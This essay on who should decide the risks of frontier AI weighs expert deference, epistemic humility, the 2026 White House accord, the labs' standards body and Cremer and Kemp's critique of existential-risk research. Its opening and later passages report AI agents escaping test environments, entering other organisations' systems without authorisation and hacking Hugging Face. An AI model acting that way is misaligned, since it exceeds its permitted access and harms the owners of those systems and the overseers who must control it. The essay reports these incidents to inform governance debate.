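# Who should judge the risks of powerful AI? The argument against relying on a few experts

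## What the dispute is about and who decides now

When a company finishes training a powerful AI model, someone must decide whether to release it, hold it back for further testing, or pause the work altogether. In late 2026 this is usually an executive at a frontier lab, one of the few companies that build the most capable models. Critics argue that nobody understands the technology well enough to justify trusting a small group of insiders (people who work in, fund or directly advise those companies) to decide. They think decisions should draw on many disciplines and on stakeholders, the people a decision affects whether or not they have a say in it. Others think the subject is too technical and fast-moving for that, and that the people closest to it are the best judges available.

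The question became pressing in 2026, when several labs disclosed that models had escaped their test environments. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists four cases in which Anthropic's Claude models reached the internet and entered other organisations' systems without authorisation, along with testing incidents at OpenAI and Meta. In one incident, OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models and code. Some OpenAI staff had raised concerns about cybersecurity months earlier. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, cites a New York Times report, based on company emails, that executives had pressed for faster model testing and that this testing lacked adequate security checks.

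Some people at the company saw the risk, but others had authority over it. In hindsight, the staff's judgement looks better. However, safety staff presumably also raise alarms that come to nothing, and an executive who stopped work for every alarm would release very little, so this episode alone does not settle whose judgement should prevail next time.

### Three things called humility

Almost everyone in the dispute appeals to humility, but not all of them mean the same thing by it. Epistemic humility means holding beliefs no more firmly than the evidence allows, and acting as someone who may be wrong. Deference means adopting another person's judgement because they are better placed to know. Institutional humility means designing procedures on the assumption that those in charge will sometimes be wrong, so that somebody notices an error in time to undo it.

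Suppose a lab's policy is to release a model only if the chance that it enables a severe cyber-attack is below 2 per cent. The head of testing puts the chance at 1 per cent, and a director with no technical training has to vote. If she defers to that estimate, she votes to release. If she instead considers how reliable the tests are, she may think there is an 80 per cent chance that they were sound and a 20 per cent chance that they missed a whole class of attack. She puts the risk of a severe attack at 1 per cent in the first case and 20 per cent in the second. Her overall estimate is then 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 20, or 4.8 per cent, and she votes against release. A colleague who thinks mainly about institutions would worry less about whose estimate is right. He would propose releasing the model to a few hundred vetted users, with a separate team that monitors for problems and has the authority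 to withdraw it on grounds the board has written down in advance.

Deference leads to different decisions in different cases. If the head of testing had said 6 per cent and the director had privately thought the danger overblown, deference would have meant holding back. Epistemic humility can also favour release when the evidence of danger is as thin as the evidence of safety and delay does harm, for instance by keeping a useful medical tool from patients. An appeal to humility therefore does not by itself support caution or consulting more people. The critics argue that nobody understands the risks well enough and conclude that more people should be brought in. That conclusion needs further support, because newcomers improve a decision only if they know things that the insiders do not, or at least make different mistakes. Newcomers may also have a right to take part whether or not they improve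 the decision, but that is a separate argument.

### Four questions inside one decision

Deciding whether to release a model involves at least four questions. The first is what the model can do, such as whether it can break into a well-defended network without human help. Testers at the lab, or outside evaluators with access to the model, should answer this because nobody else has better methods, though theirs are imperfect. The second, broader question is what harm may follow. That depends on who gets hold of the model, how quickly hospitals and power companies repair their software, and what criminals find profitable. A machine-learning engineer is no better qualified to judge this than a security official or an economist who studies crime.

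Testing cannot determine how much risk is acceptable. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has said that the world should put up with "some bad things happening" in return for AI's benefits and people's freedom to use it as they choose. Austin (2026), in *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now*, objects that nobody elected him to make that choice, and cites a poll in which 86 per cent of Americans supported independent safety standards even if these slowed AI development. The poll is weak evidence of how much delay people would tolerate, since respondents could agree without having to accept any. But it does show a disagreement over what the benefits are worth and who should bear the danger, which might remain even if Altman were right about every technical fact and the respondents wrong about most of them.

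Austin's complaint about election concerns the remaining question, who has the right to decide. An engineer can establish what load a bridge will carry, and most people would be foolish to argue with her about it. But her knowledge gives her no right to decide whether the town builds the bridge, or whose houses come down to make room for it. Conversely, a parliament may have the right to decide whether a model goes on sale without knowing what the model can do.

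In practice the four questions overlap. How much proof to demand before calling a model safe depends partly on which mistake would be worse, a problem philosophers call inductive risk. Keeping the questions separate is still useful because it exposes a common shortcut in reasoning. President Donald Trump, who favours letting AI companies police themselves, told reporters that it was very hard for anyone to come in and examine the models because they were so complex. If he is right, that is a reason to rely on the companies for facts about capability, but not yet a reason to let them choose the acceptable level of risk for everybody else.

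### Who decides in late 2026

In the United States, where the best-known frontier labs are based, the labs' leaders make most of these decisions, and little federal law constrains them. Duball reports that Congress remains deadlocked over AI legislation, which Trump opposes, and that state legislatures have concentrated on narrower subjects such as chatbots and automated decision-making. Courts can make a company pay for harm after it happens, and OpenAI already faces a class action over the Hugging Face hack. Abroad, the European Union's AI Act binds companies that offer models in the EU, and a United Nations scientific panel assesses the evidence on AI but cannot make rules.

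The executives speak of safety as theirs to judge. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Altman postponed OpenAI's initial public offering until the company could "make confident safety decisions". In the same week, Anthropic's leaked prospectus warned prospective investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or, on wider definitions, of permanently losing a good future.

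A lab can release a model on its own authority, but pausing is harder. A lab that pauses alone may fall behind its rivals, and agreeing with them to pause may break competition law. According to Austin, the companies have called antitrust law the biggest obstacle to coordinating on safety, and Trump threatened them with the government's "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power" if they tried to slow development.

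#### The White House accord

The administration has preferred voluntary agreements. In August 2026 it settled on a voluntary framework with the leading companies and kept the rulebook private, which displeased smaller labs, according to Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*. On 29 September, Trump and executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed a public document, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, also known as the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI in general, as Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) point out in *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*, so the accord is not limited to future systems that surpass human intelligence.

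The text fills one page, with a second for signatures. Mascellino describes four layers of control that companies training and deploying frontier models "should" establish:

- The company monitors the capabilities and alignment of its models (alignment being, roughly, whether they behave as their makers intend) during training and deployment. This covers cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and models that hack into systems in unintended ways.
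- An internal team checks that the monitoring works and that somebody fixes the problems it turns up.
- An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls are working.
- An independent committee of the company's board of directors receives reports from all of the above and makes sure that repairs happen.

The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set standards, and the text allows for the measures to become law later.

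The design reflects a good deal of institutional humility, since most of the layers exist to catch failures in another. But the accord does not legally require companies to keep every layer in place, and Trump described it only as "morally binding". TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* adds that companies can apparently choose their own evaluators and need not publish the findings. According to Mascellino, the auditor assesses controls but cannot block a release that the company's leaders support. None of the four layers includes the people whom a release would affect.

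Reactions to the accord divide mostly over whether it is enough. Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta each called it a start, while Trump's adviser David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, a post for the libertarian Cato Institute, considers it in many ways a positive step that leaves other governance questions unanswered. The Atlantic Council's *What could make AI self-regulation work?* (2026) argues that the accord needs binding enforcement or federal oversight to work at all.

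#### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force to coordinate federal policy on AI. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it. The other officials named that day were Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which handles consumer protection and competition; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office. They report to Trump and his chief of staff.

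The Force will also reach out to consumers, public-interest groups, religious organisations, infrastructure providers and AI companies, according to the Associated Press story in Fortune, *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). Unlike the accord, this promises wider participation, but the promise is weak because outreach can mean anything from a public hearing to a phone call and gives these groups no vote.

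*Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026) also lists the vice president, the defence and Treasury secretaries and Sacks as members. The task force has 120 days, until about the start of February 2027, to report on the risks and opportunities of AI and on the federal government's responsibilities.

The Super Intelligence Force cannot compel a lab to do anything. Stan (2026), in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*, notes that it has neither statutory authority nor a budget. Some of its members have powers through their other jobs. Ferguson's FTC is investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, over agents that escaped their test environments. At the time of the announcement, Stan expected formal demands within weeks. Such an investigation can force a company to answer questions and may end in penalties, but it does not require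 the company to get outside approval before releasing a model.

#### The labs' own standards body

Meanwhile, OpenAI said on 15 September that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body of their own, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The Information reported in *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* that the three companies hoped to launch the body by the end of the year or early in 2027, without government oversight. Its tentative name is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. Stan (2026) writes in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that the labs had first wanted federal oversight, but that this plan stalled when a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the administration.

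The Authority would set the rules for how labs test models before release, how they report safety incidents, and how outside auditors earn certification. Certification could fix one weakness of the accord, since a company that must pick its auditor from a strict list has less room to pick a lenient one. In September, according to 李 in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese summary of The Information's reporting, a working group was still debating whether the Authority should run tests itself and how it would divide that work with the Commerce Department's existing testing centre. The group did not expect to cover Meta or many developers of open models at first. The Authority would also set the criteria for which models need evaluation, and some people in the industry feared that it would become a barrier to competitors.

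The candidates under discussion for its senior posts included Condoleezza Rice, the former secretary of state. Those for scientific adviser included Beth Barnes, the founder of METR, and Paul Christiano, who sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. The group had not yet approached every candidate.

The Authority's founders have not set out any enforcement powers, so it is unknown what the Authority could do to a lab that ignored its standards. They modelled it on FINRA, the self-regulatory organisation for American brokerage firms. Austin objects that FINRA works only because a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, oversees it, and that the Authority would have no such oversight.

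### Three positions

There are roughly three positions on who should decide. Some people would leave decisions to a small group of experts who know the systems well and can act quickly. Others would include social scientists, security specialists, doctors and other experts alongside computer scientists. Still others would give the public a say, through elected bodies or groups of ordinary citizens who hear evidence and deliberate. People can combine these positions. For example, someone might want a dozen engineers to judge what a system can do and voters to decide how much risk is acceptable.

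## The case for leaving decisions to a small expert group

People who would leave AI decisions to a small group of experts make four main claims. Judging a frontier model takes specialised knowledge, some of which nobody can write down. People inside the labs see models that outsiders do not. Some of what they find is too dangerous to publish. Finally, a small group can follow one coherent policy and answer for the results, while a large one may bargain its way to a compromise that nobody intended. Supporters often add that small groups are quick. Another argument, from humility, is that non-specialists who doubt their own judgement should follow people who know more.

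### What insiders know

The philosopher Michael Polanyi used the term tacit knowledge for skills that people have but cannot fully put into words. In *The TEA Set*, Harry Collins (1974) studied laboratories trying to copy a new kind of laser. None succeeded from written accounts alone, and those that did succeed had contact with people who had already built one. Training AI models probably involves similar know-how. An engineer who has watched hundreds of training runs may sense that one is going wrong before she can say why, and a panel that reads her report will miss part of what she knows.

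Some of the checking also takes specialists. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), a post on a cryptography blog, points out that a computer-verifiable proof still depends heavily on the wording of the theorem. It often takes a human expert to tell whether that wording captures the claim that matters.

The labs also have the advantage of private access to their newest models, while outsiders who study only released models are always judging older technology. But the labs have this advantage because they control access. A company can give outside testers the same access, as some already do, so the advantage is at least as good a reason to give more people access as it is to leave the decision to those who already have it.

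People who are good at building a system are also not necessarily good at foreseeing its social effects. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein (2009) concluded that people develop trustworthy intuitions when their surroundings are regular enough to predict and they can learn those regularities through practice and feedback. An engineer who changes a training method often learns within days whether it worked. Someone who predicts that a model will increase fraud or weaken schools may wait years for an answer, and by then many other things will have changed. The same person can therefore have good instincts about training and poor ones about society. Orville Wright wrote in 1917 that he and his brother had expected the aeroplane to make further wars practically impossible. One inventor's mistake proves little, but it illustrates how someone can understand a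 machine well and still misjudge its effects.

In forecasting social harm, insiders have the advantage of knowing roughly what the next models will be able to do. A sociologist without that knowledge may carefully predict the effects of the wrong technology. Such forecasts therefore need insiders, but insiders alone are not enough.

### Secrecy and the cryptography disclosure

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced in a joint statement that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography (the mathematics that keeps messages private and proves who sent them) that protects the internet. The companies told the US government first and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They have not named any algorithm, and they are withholding their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries. According to the statement,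 the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public and do not affect the US government's post-quantum standards, which are newer methods meant to withstand quantum computers.

VandeHei (2026) reports in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that by then the labs and the Trump administration had been talking privately since the summer, after the labs made much faster progress than expected on the mathematics behind encryption. The National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks codes and intercepts communications for the United States, asked the labs to pause this work. Anthropic has held it back since October and Google nearly stopped its own in November, according to *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters story published by Geo News.

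Secrecy about the method is easy to defend here. An attacker who learned it could start work at once, while banks, hospitals and governments may need years to replace their cryptography. Even knowing the algorithm's name would help a rival work out the method. Most defenders lose little by not knowing it, because they need to move to the post-quantum standards whatever the details of the attack.

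The secret may not last, though. Two companies separately found weaknesses within months, so a third could presumably do the same, and some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind American ones. Christopher Soghoian, an independent security expert quoted by Geo News, thinks restrictions on American labs will fail because "there is no way to maintain a monopoly over math."

#### Custody or authority

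The disclosure is good evidence for letting a small group control who sees a dangerous detail. It is much weaker evidence for letting a small group decide what everyone else must do about it, because most of the decisions that followed did not depend on the secret method.

Deadlines for replacing old cryptography differ. The NSA urged operators of the most sensitive US networks to "immediately accelerate" the change, and the two companies brought their own deadline forward to the first half of 2027. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre kept its existing timetable, which gives the highest-priority systems until the end of 2030. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) reports that the Centre's chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, had learned of the discovery from the Americans through classified channels and told journalists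 that it was new and valid. Part of the difference in deadlines must come from the systems themselves, since a company can update its own servers faster than a country can update its power stations. But a deadline also depends on how much expense and disruption people will accept for a given reduction in risk, which a legislature can debate without seeing the mathematics.

The pause on research is a similar case. The NSA wanted one, but Anthropic and OpenAI cited Shafi Goldwasser, a Turing Award-winning cryptographer, for the view that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making the same discoveries. These are all experts, and several know the secret, yet they disagree about what to do. One source told Reuters that the pause had already set Anthropic back nearly two months. Whether that delay was justified depends on how likely a theft was, how much harm it would have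 done, and how much weight to give the research that did not happen.

Sam Altman of OpenAI endorsed government control in this area when he told a podcast that officials were right to claim the decision about "who sees what when", an almost exact description of custody. But he also called encryption a special case because the government has such a strong interest in it, so his remark offers little support for applying the same arrangement to AI in general. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, went further on 8 December and proposed that government institutions and national laboratories might have sole use of certain dangerous capabilities, including the ability to break encryption.

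Controls on a secret tend to spread to related work. The NSA is considering security clearances for people in the AI industry who do sensitive cryptographic work, and a right for itself to see significant findings first. Anthropic has barred all its customers from using Claude to develop new ways of breaking widely used cryptography, and concedes that the safeguards may block some legitimate work, including the design of new cryptography. Grubbs (2026), in *Un cri de cœur chiffré*, accepts the safety concerns as legitimate but fears a catastrophe for public research. He expects large companies to negotiate exemptions while start-ups and independent researchers get none. As an academic cryptographer he has a stake in this, but what he describes is plausible, and it would leave fewer people able to check the insiders' claims. Anthropic expects the change to affect less than 0.006 per cent of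 sessions on its Opus models, but cryptographers are such a small share of users that this figure does not show how much of their work will be affected.

Withholding the details also confused the public. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no 'immediate threat'*, describes a messy disclosure followed by increasingly dire speculation, including fears that banks were days or weeks from being vulnerable. Bitcoin, which depends on cryptography, fell sharply. The companies might have prevented some of this, without revealing anything about the method, by giving their reassurances three days earlier, alongside the government's warning.

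Researchers can still publish openly when the danger is lower. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described attacks on HAWK, a digital signature scheme, and on a reduced version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. Neither attack affected any system in use. It seems sensible to publish harmless findings and hold back dangerous ones, although in July the company itself judged which findings were harmless.

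### Who answers for the policy

Even a small panel can contradict itself, although small groups are supposed to be better at keeping a policy coherent. Suppose a panel of three will hold back a model only if it can break into hospital networks and the hospitals are unprepared. Ana believes both. Ben believes that the model can break in but thinks the hospitals are ready. Chloe thinks the hospitals are unprepared but doubts that the model can break in. If they vote on each question separately, majorities accept both grounds for holding the model back, yet two of the three want to release it. In *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (2002), Christian List and Philip Pettit proved that no voting procedure meeting a few reasonable conditions can always avoid this kind of inconsistency.

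But the difficulty can arise with only three members, so keeping a group small does not solve it. Giving one person the final word can solve it. So can agreeing on a rule in advance, such as voting only on the two factual questions and letting the answers settle the release, though a panel of fifty could adopt the same rule.

A better argument is that a small group makes responsibility clear. If a dozen named people decide, everybody knows whom to blame, whereas the members of a large committee can blame one another. But this works only if outsiders can find out what the group decided. VandeHei reports that the NSA scrutinises unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several of them. "In some ways, it's like a secret regulatory regime," he writes, though he also calls the cryptography effort "smart, proactive thinking".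 Even if he is right about that effort, voters who do not know the review exists cannot hold anyone to account when officials wrongly stop a useful model or let a dangerous one through.

The reviewers also depend on the companies they review. On 2 December the White House's cyber office (ONCD), the NSA and the government's civilian cybersecurity agency (CISA) published their assessment that there was no immediate and widespread threat, and noted that they had reached it in consultation with the technology companies. They had little choice, since the companies had made the discoveries, but the public was therefore relying on a small group of people who had all talked to one another. One way to keep the secret and still have some accountability is to brief legislators behind closed doors, as American intelligence agencies already do with committees of Congress.

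### Humility as a reason to defer

Someone who knows little about AI might conclude that humility means letting specialists decide. Lewis (2017) defends the underlying idea in *In defence of epistemic modesty*. He argues that in almost all cases, people should believe what an idealised consensus of experts would believe, and give their own conviction no more weight than that of any other equally good judge.

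Lewis starts with two people, Adam and Beatrice, who are equally good at identifying trees. They share all their evidence, but Adam remains 80 per cent confident that a certain tree is an oak and Beatrice only 40 per cent. A bystander who knows nothing about trees has no reason to favour either of them and should settle on 60 per cent. Lewis argues that Adam and Beatrice should do the same, since neither has any more reason than the bystander to think Adam the better judge. If Adam moves back towards 80 per cent because the shape of the leaves still convinces him, he counts the same evidence twice, since he already took the leaves into account in reaching that figure.

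If each person's error is random and independent of the others', the typical error of an average falls with the square root of the number of people, so the average of 100 judgments is about ten times as accurate as a single one. Where some people know far more than others, Lewis thinks the rest should defer to them almost entirely. He compares a layperson's brain to a sundial and an expert's to an atomic clock, since nobody who can read the clock should adjust its time to account for the sundial.

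Lewis also asks people who dismiss experts as biased, "How are you better?" Even if a critic shows that lab researchers are too optimistic because their wealth depends on AI, she has not shown that her own estimate is more accurate. She may have biases too, and the researchers still know more about the models. Showing that insiders are unreliable does not justify replacing them with people whose judgment is worse.

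Still, Lewis's argument gives little help to a small group that wants to decide alone. He thinks people should defer to experts as a whole class, so a lab's chief scientist should defer to her peers elsewhere just as a layperson should. Where the experts disagree, he advises people not to be confident in any answer, and AI researchers disagree widely about extinction. He also writes that people who think they have seen something the experts missed are usually mistaken. The natural test is to make the evidence public and see whether the experts change their minds. A lab that keeps its evidence secret avoids that test, though sharing it with a few cleared specialists, as happened with the cryptographic findings, is a partial substitute.

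People who defer to others can still voice their own views. *In defence of epistemic modesty* distinguishes the probability someone reaches on her own from the one she settles on after taking other people's views into account. Reporting the first in public is usually more helpful, because otherwise everybody repeats the consensus and nobody adds information to it. A junior tester who thinks a model is dangerous can tell her seniors so, even if she accepts that they disagree and are probably right.

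#### Yudkowsky's objection

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer best known for his warnings about advanced AI, rejected this sort of modesty in his book *Inadequate Equilibria* (2017). His main example is the Bank of Japan, which employed professional economists. Yudkowsky was not an economist, but he sided with economics bloggers who thought the bank's monetary policy was far too tight. When the bank loosened its policy in 2013, he took the growth that followed as evidence that the bloggers had been right.

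Yudkowsky does not think amateurs can generally outdo professionals. He would bet against almost anyone who claims to know that a share price is wrong, because traders who spot an error can make money by correcting it. Nobody could make money by correcting the Bank of Japan, and its governors lost little personally if they were wrong. He therefore recommends checking what happens to people inside an institution when they are wrong, and trusting it more where someone has both the motive and the means to correct the mistake.

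This test gives different results for different questions about AI. If a lab exaggerates how well its model writes software, customers and rivals find out quickly. If it underestimates a slow social harm, other people suffer most of it, possibly years later, and hardly anyone profits from proving the lab wrong in advance. So outsiders have more reason to trust labs about what their models can do than about the consequences.

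The test is easy to abuse. In *Living in an inadequate world*, a chapter of the same book, Yudkowsky warns that sloppy reasoners will find some way to dismiss any experts, even physicists on the Higgs boson: "You will detect inadequacy every time you go looking for it". Lewis's question remains a useful check on anyone who distrusts the labs' incentives but not her own. But his advice is about what to believe, and a legislator who accepts the experts' estimate can still require a second team to test the model.

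### When the experts disagree

Deferring to experts requires knowing who they are. In *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001), Alvin Goldman asked how a novice who cannot judge a subject herself can reasonably choose between two specialists who contradict each other. He identified five sources of evidence she could use.

A hypothetical legislator consults two AI researchers. Ruth, who works at a frontier lab, puts the risk of human extinction from AI this century at 1 per cent. Imran, who works at a safety non-profit, puts it at 30 per cent.

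Goldman's novice can begin with the arguments that the two experts give for their own views and against each other's. The legislator may be unable to tell whether training is likely to produce a model with hidden goals, but she can notice if Imran answers each of Ruth's objections while Ruth ignores his. This is weak evidence that he is right, because he may be the better debater. She can also ask whether other experts agree with one side. Their number matters less if they are repeating one another, so fifty of Ruth's colleagues who rely on the same internal tests, or fifty of Imran's who took their view from the same book, may provide little more evidence than one of them would.

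The next source is the judgement of people who assess experts, as expressed in degrees, prizes and academic posts. If Ruth has a famous prize for machine learning, the legislator has good reason to believe her about machine learning. No comparable qualification exists for forecasting extinction, which also depends on politics, war and biology. The legislator can also consider the experts' interests and biases. Ruth probably owns shares that would lose value if governments restricted AI, and Imran's salary may come from donors who worry about extinction. The legislator might reasonably think Ruth has more at stake financially, but neither expert is disinterested, and people can form strong opinions without being paid for them.

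Goldman thought that past track records might be the novice's best source of evidence. A layperson who cannot follow an astronomer's calculations can still see whether the eclipse arrives on time. Nobody has a track record of predicting extinction, and nobody can acquire a useful one. The legislator could check how well Ruth and Imran predicted the progress of AI, or the escapes from test environments in 2026, and place more trust in whoever did better. But skill at predicting next year's models may not carry over to predicting how a society will cope with them.

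None of these sources comes close to settling whether the legislator should believe 1 per cent or 30. She would do better to treat the disagreement as part of her evidence and look for policies that make sense across much of that range. The same sources are far more useful for narrower questions. The attack on HAWK ran in a few hours against a weakened version of the scheme. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* explains that its discoverers could therefore send the code to anyone who wanted to check that it worked. For the undisclosed weaknesses, outsiders have to rely on people like Whitehouse. His confirmation is stronger evidence if his agency checked the mathematics itself than if it passed on the NSA's conclusion.

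### The argument from voter ignorance

Another defence of expert rule is based on the shortcomings of voters. Jason Brennan (2016), in *Against Democracy*, argues that most voters know very little about politics, and that this is predictable because one vote has almost no chance of changing an election. A voter who spends her weekends studying policy gives up that time and gets almost nothing in return. Many of those who do follow politics support their side as they would a sports team and ignore evidence against it.

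Brennan then compares an electorate to a jury. If jurors convict a defendant without listening to the evidence, or because they dislike his religion, they wrong him, and nobody should enforce their verdict. He concludes that people have a right to have high-stakes political decisions made competently and in good faith. An ignorant electorate violates that right because its choices bind everyone, including those who voted the other way. He favours trying forms of epistocracy, in which people with more knowledge have more power. One version would give extra votes to citizens who pass a test of basic political knowledge.

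This argument seems to suit AI, because few voters could explain how a model works and a mistake could affect everybody. But Brennan's schemes are very different from rule by a few executives. Even if only a tenth of American adults passed a qualifying test, more than 20 million people would have power, and most of them would have no connection with the labs.

Brennan's own standard gives critics of epistocracy a strong reply, because it requires good faith as well as competence. A test can measure some kinds of competence, but it cannot show whose interests the successful candidates will serve. David Estlund (2008) also argued in *Democratic Authority* that any group a state selects for its knowledge may share biases that nobody can detect or correct for. Elections offer some protection against this, even when voters are ignorant. A woman who loses her savings to an AI-assisted fraud does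 not need to understand the model to know that something went wrong. She can vote against the officials who let it happen, which gives officials a reason to care about her savings beforehand.

Brennan could answer that this protection works only when voters can trace a harm to its cause, which they often fail to do, and only when there is another election. No voters would be left to punish a mistake that killed everyone, so his worry about incompetent decisions is strongest for existential risks. But a small group's mistake would also go unpunished, and the group would be less likely to discover it in time if nobody outside could examine its reasoning.

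## The case for drawing on many disciplines

One way to catch a small group's mistakes is to leave decisions with experts but choose them from more fields. An economist or a specialist in industrial accidents may notice something that a dozen machine-learning engineers would all miss. The best-known version of this argument concerns the whole field of existential risk, which includes AI as one of its main subjects. *Democratising Risk* (Cremer and Kemp, 2021) criticised that field from within, as Carla Zoe Cremer worked at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and Luke Kemp at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER). Cremer and Kemp (2024) kept the main argument when they turned the paper into a book chapter.

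### Cremer and Kemp's argument

The argument has four premises:

- Any definition of existential risk that covers more than extinction depends on a view about which futures are good.
- The people who supply that view are few, hold unusual values, and get much of their money from very rich donors.
- Their methods concentrate on hazards, such as a dangerous technology, and neglect the conditions that determine how much damage a hazard does.
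- A field with these faults may recommend policies that themselves cause great harm.

Cremer and Kemp conclude that the field should recruit more widely and that ordinary citizens should judge its policy recommendations.

#### Values inside the definitions

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the field its standard definition of existential risk: a risk that threatens to wipe out intelligent life that began on Earth, or to permanently and drastically destroy its potential for desirable development. He explains the second part in terms of technological maturity, roughly the greatest economic productivity and control over nature that anyone could achieve. By that standard, a billion years of sustainable and fair living without much new technology would be an existential catastrophe, as would extinction in a nuclear war. Cremer and Kemp doubt that many people would see it that way.

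Two analysts can agree on every forecast about AI and still disagree about policy because they define existential risk differently. More evidence about AI would not resolve this disagreement. Suppose both think that building advanced AI carries a 10 per cent chance of extinction, and that a ban would remove this danger but carry a 30 per cent chance of permanent stagnation. The analyst who counts only extinction favours the ban, because it cuts the risk from 10 per cent to zero. The analyst who follows Bostrom and also counts permanent stagnation opposes it, because it raises the risk from 10 per cent to 30.

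Later writers have tried to define existential risk without choosing a goal. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord defines it as a threat to humanity's long-term potential. He would leave people to work out what that potential is in a "Long Reflection", after they have made the world safe. Cremer and Kemp reply that nobody can identify threats to humanity's potential without some idea of what that potential is. They would rather study the probability of extinction separately from the ethics of which futures are worth having. This would at least reduce confusion, since journalists often report Ord's one-in-six estimate for existential catastrophe as if it were the chance of extinction.

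The premise is much weaker for extinction itself, which most people want to avoid, as Cremer and Kemp agree. Someone who worries only that AI will kill everybody can accept their criticism of Bostrom and continue the same research. But she still has to decide how much people should give up to make extinction less likely, which she can't determine from that research.

#### Unusual values and rich donors

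Cremer and Kemp call the field's dominant outlook the techno-utopian approach. It combines transhumanism, the belief that there is value in people becoming something more than human, with total utilitarianism, the aim of maximizing total well-being regardless of who enjoys it. It also includes strong longtermism, the view that in some situations people should choose whatever has the best expected effect on the far future.

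These values greatly affect the arithmetic. Cremer and Kemp cite one low estimate that 10 million billion people could live in the future even if humanity never leaves Earth. A policy that cut the risk of extinction by one in a million would then save 10 billion lives in expectation. If only the roughly 8 billion people now alive count, the same policy would save about 8,000.

The evidence that these values are unusual is mixed. Cremer and Kemp cite a survey in which 23.6 per cent of philosophers identified with consequentialism, the family of theories that includes utilitarianism. They also cite a 2007 survey of a transhumanist association, in which 90 per cent of the 760 respondents were men. Neither survey measured the beliefs of existential-risk researchers. Cremer and Kemp infer those from the field's most influential books and papers, and they concede that individual authors may not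 hold every part of the outlook.

The evidence about location and funding is better. Most people in the field worked in Oxford, Cambridge or the San Francisco Bay Area. By December 2021, Open Philanthropy had given $196 million in grants for work on potential risks from AI, although not all of that work concerned existential risk. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, was founded by the billionaires Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz.

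Cremer and Kemp think relying on one unusual outlook is dangerous when nobody knows which outlook is right, especially as the field's researchers already advise governments. They do not claim that unusual values must be wrong. They point out that *The Precipice* recommends research on making advanced AI safe but does not recommend delaying AI or putting it under democratic control. A British think tank then made similar recommendations to policymakers. These recommendations may be sensible, but they depend on the view that the benefits of advanced AI justify some risk, and many of the people who would bear that risk might disagree.

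#### Hazards and what makes them worse

Climate scientists and disaster researchers usually divide risk into several parts. If an AI model can break into hospital networks, the model is the hazard. Exposure is how many hospitals an attacker could reach with it. Vulnerability is how badly those hospitals would cope, which depends partly on whether staff can treat patients without computers. The response can also do damage, for instance if officials disconnect every hospital in the country to stop the attack. Testing the model reveals little beyond the hazard.

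Cremer and Kemp argue that existential-risk researchers mostly study lists of hazards. Ord, for example, considers supervolcanoes, but a smaller eruption in the wrong place could also be catastrophic if it disrupted infrastructure that much of the world relies on. Other researchers in the field have since made a similar point. A statement of principles published by CSER (2024) says that Covid-19, which was far from the worst possible pandemic, showed how one catastrophe can leave societies less able to deal with other problems.

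Cremer and Kemp suspect that researchers neglect exposure because they assume that dangerous technologies will arrive whatever anyone does. They offer the 1976 convention against hostile uses of weather modification as a counterexample, because it seems to have curtailed further research. This is only modest evidence, since armies may have expected little from controlling the weather and so given up little. Their complaint that the field rarely asks how to stop a dangerous technology is out of date. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, one of the organisations they had discussed, published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems.

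Studying vulnerability helps more with some dangers than with others. If a future AI system could defeat any defence, making hospitals sturdier would achieve little, and preventing anyone from building the system would matter far more. For fraud, hacking and many kinds of accident, society's vulnerability may matter as much as the model itself.

#### Knowledge and legitimacy

Only the premise about methods is purely about knowledge. If researchers ignore what is known about disasters, their forecasts will be worse, and hiring disaster specialists should help. The premise about definitions is mainly about legitimacy, because research cannot establish how much a fair but technologically modest future is worth. The other two premises involve both. A narrow group may overlook important facts, and it has no mandate to choose risks for everyone else. Harmful recommendations can come from bad forecasts,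 but Cremer and Kemp also fear that governments will use the threat of extinction to justify emergency powers.

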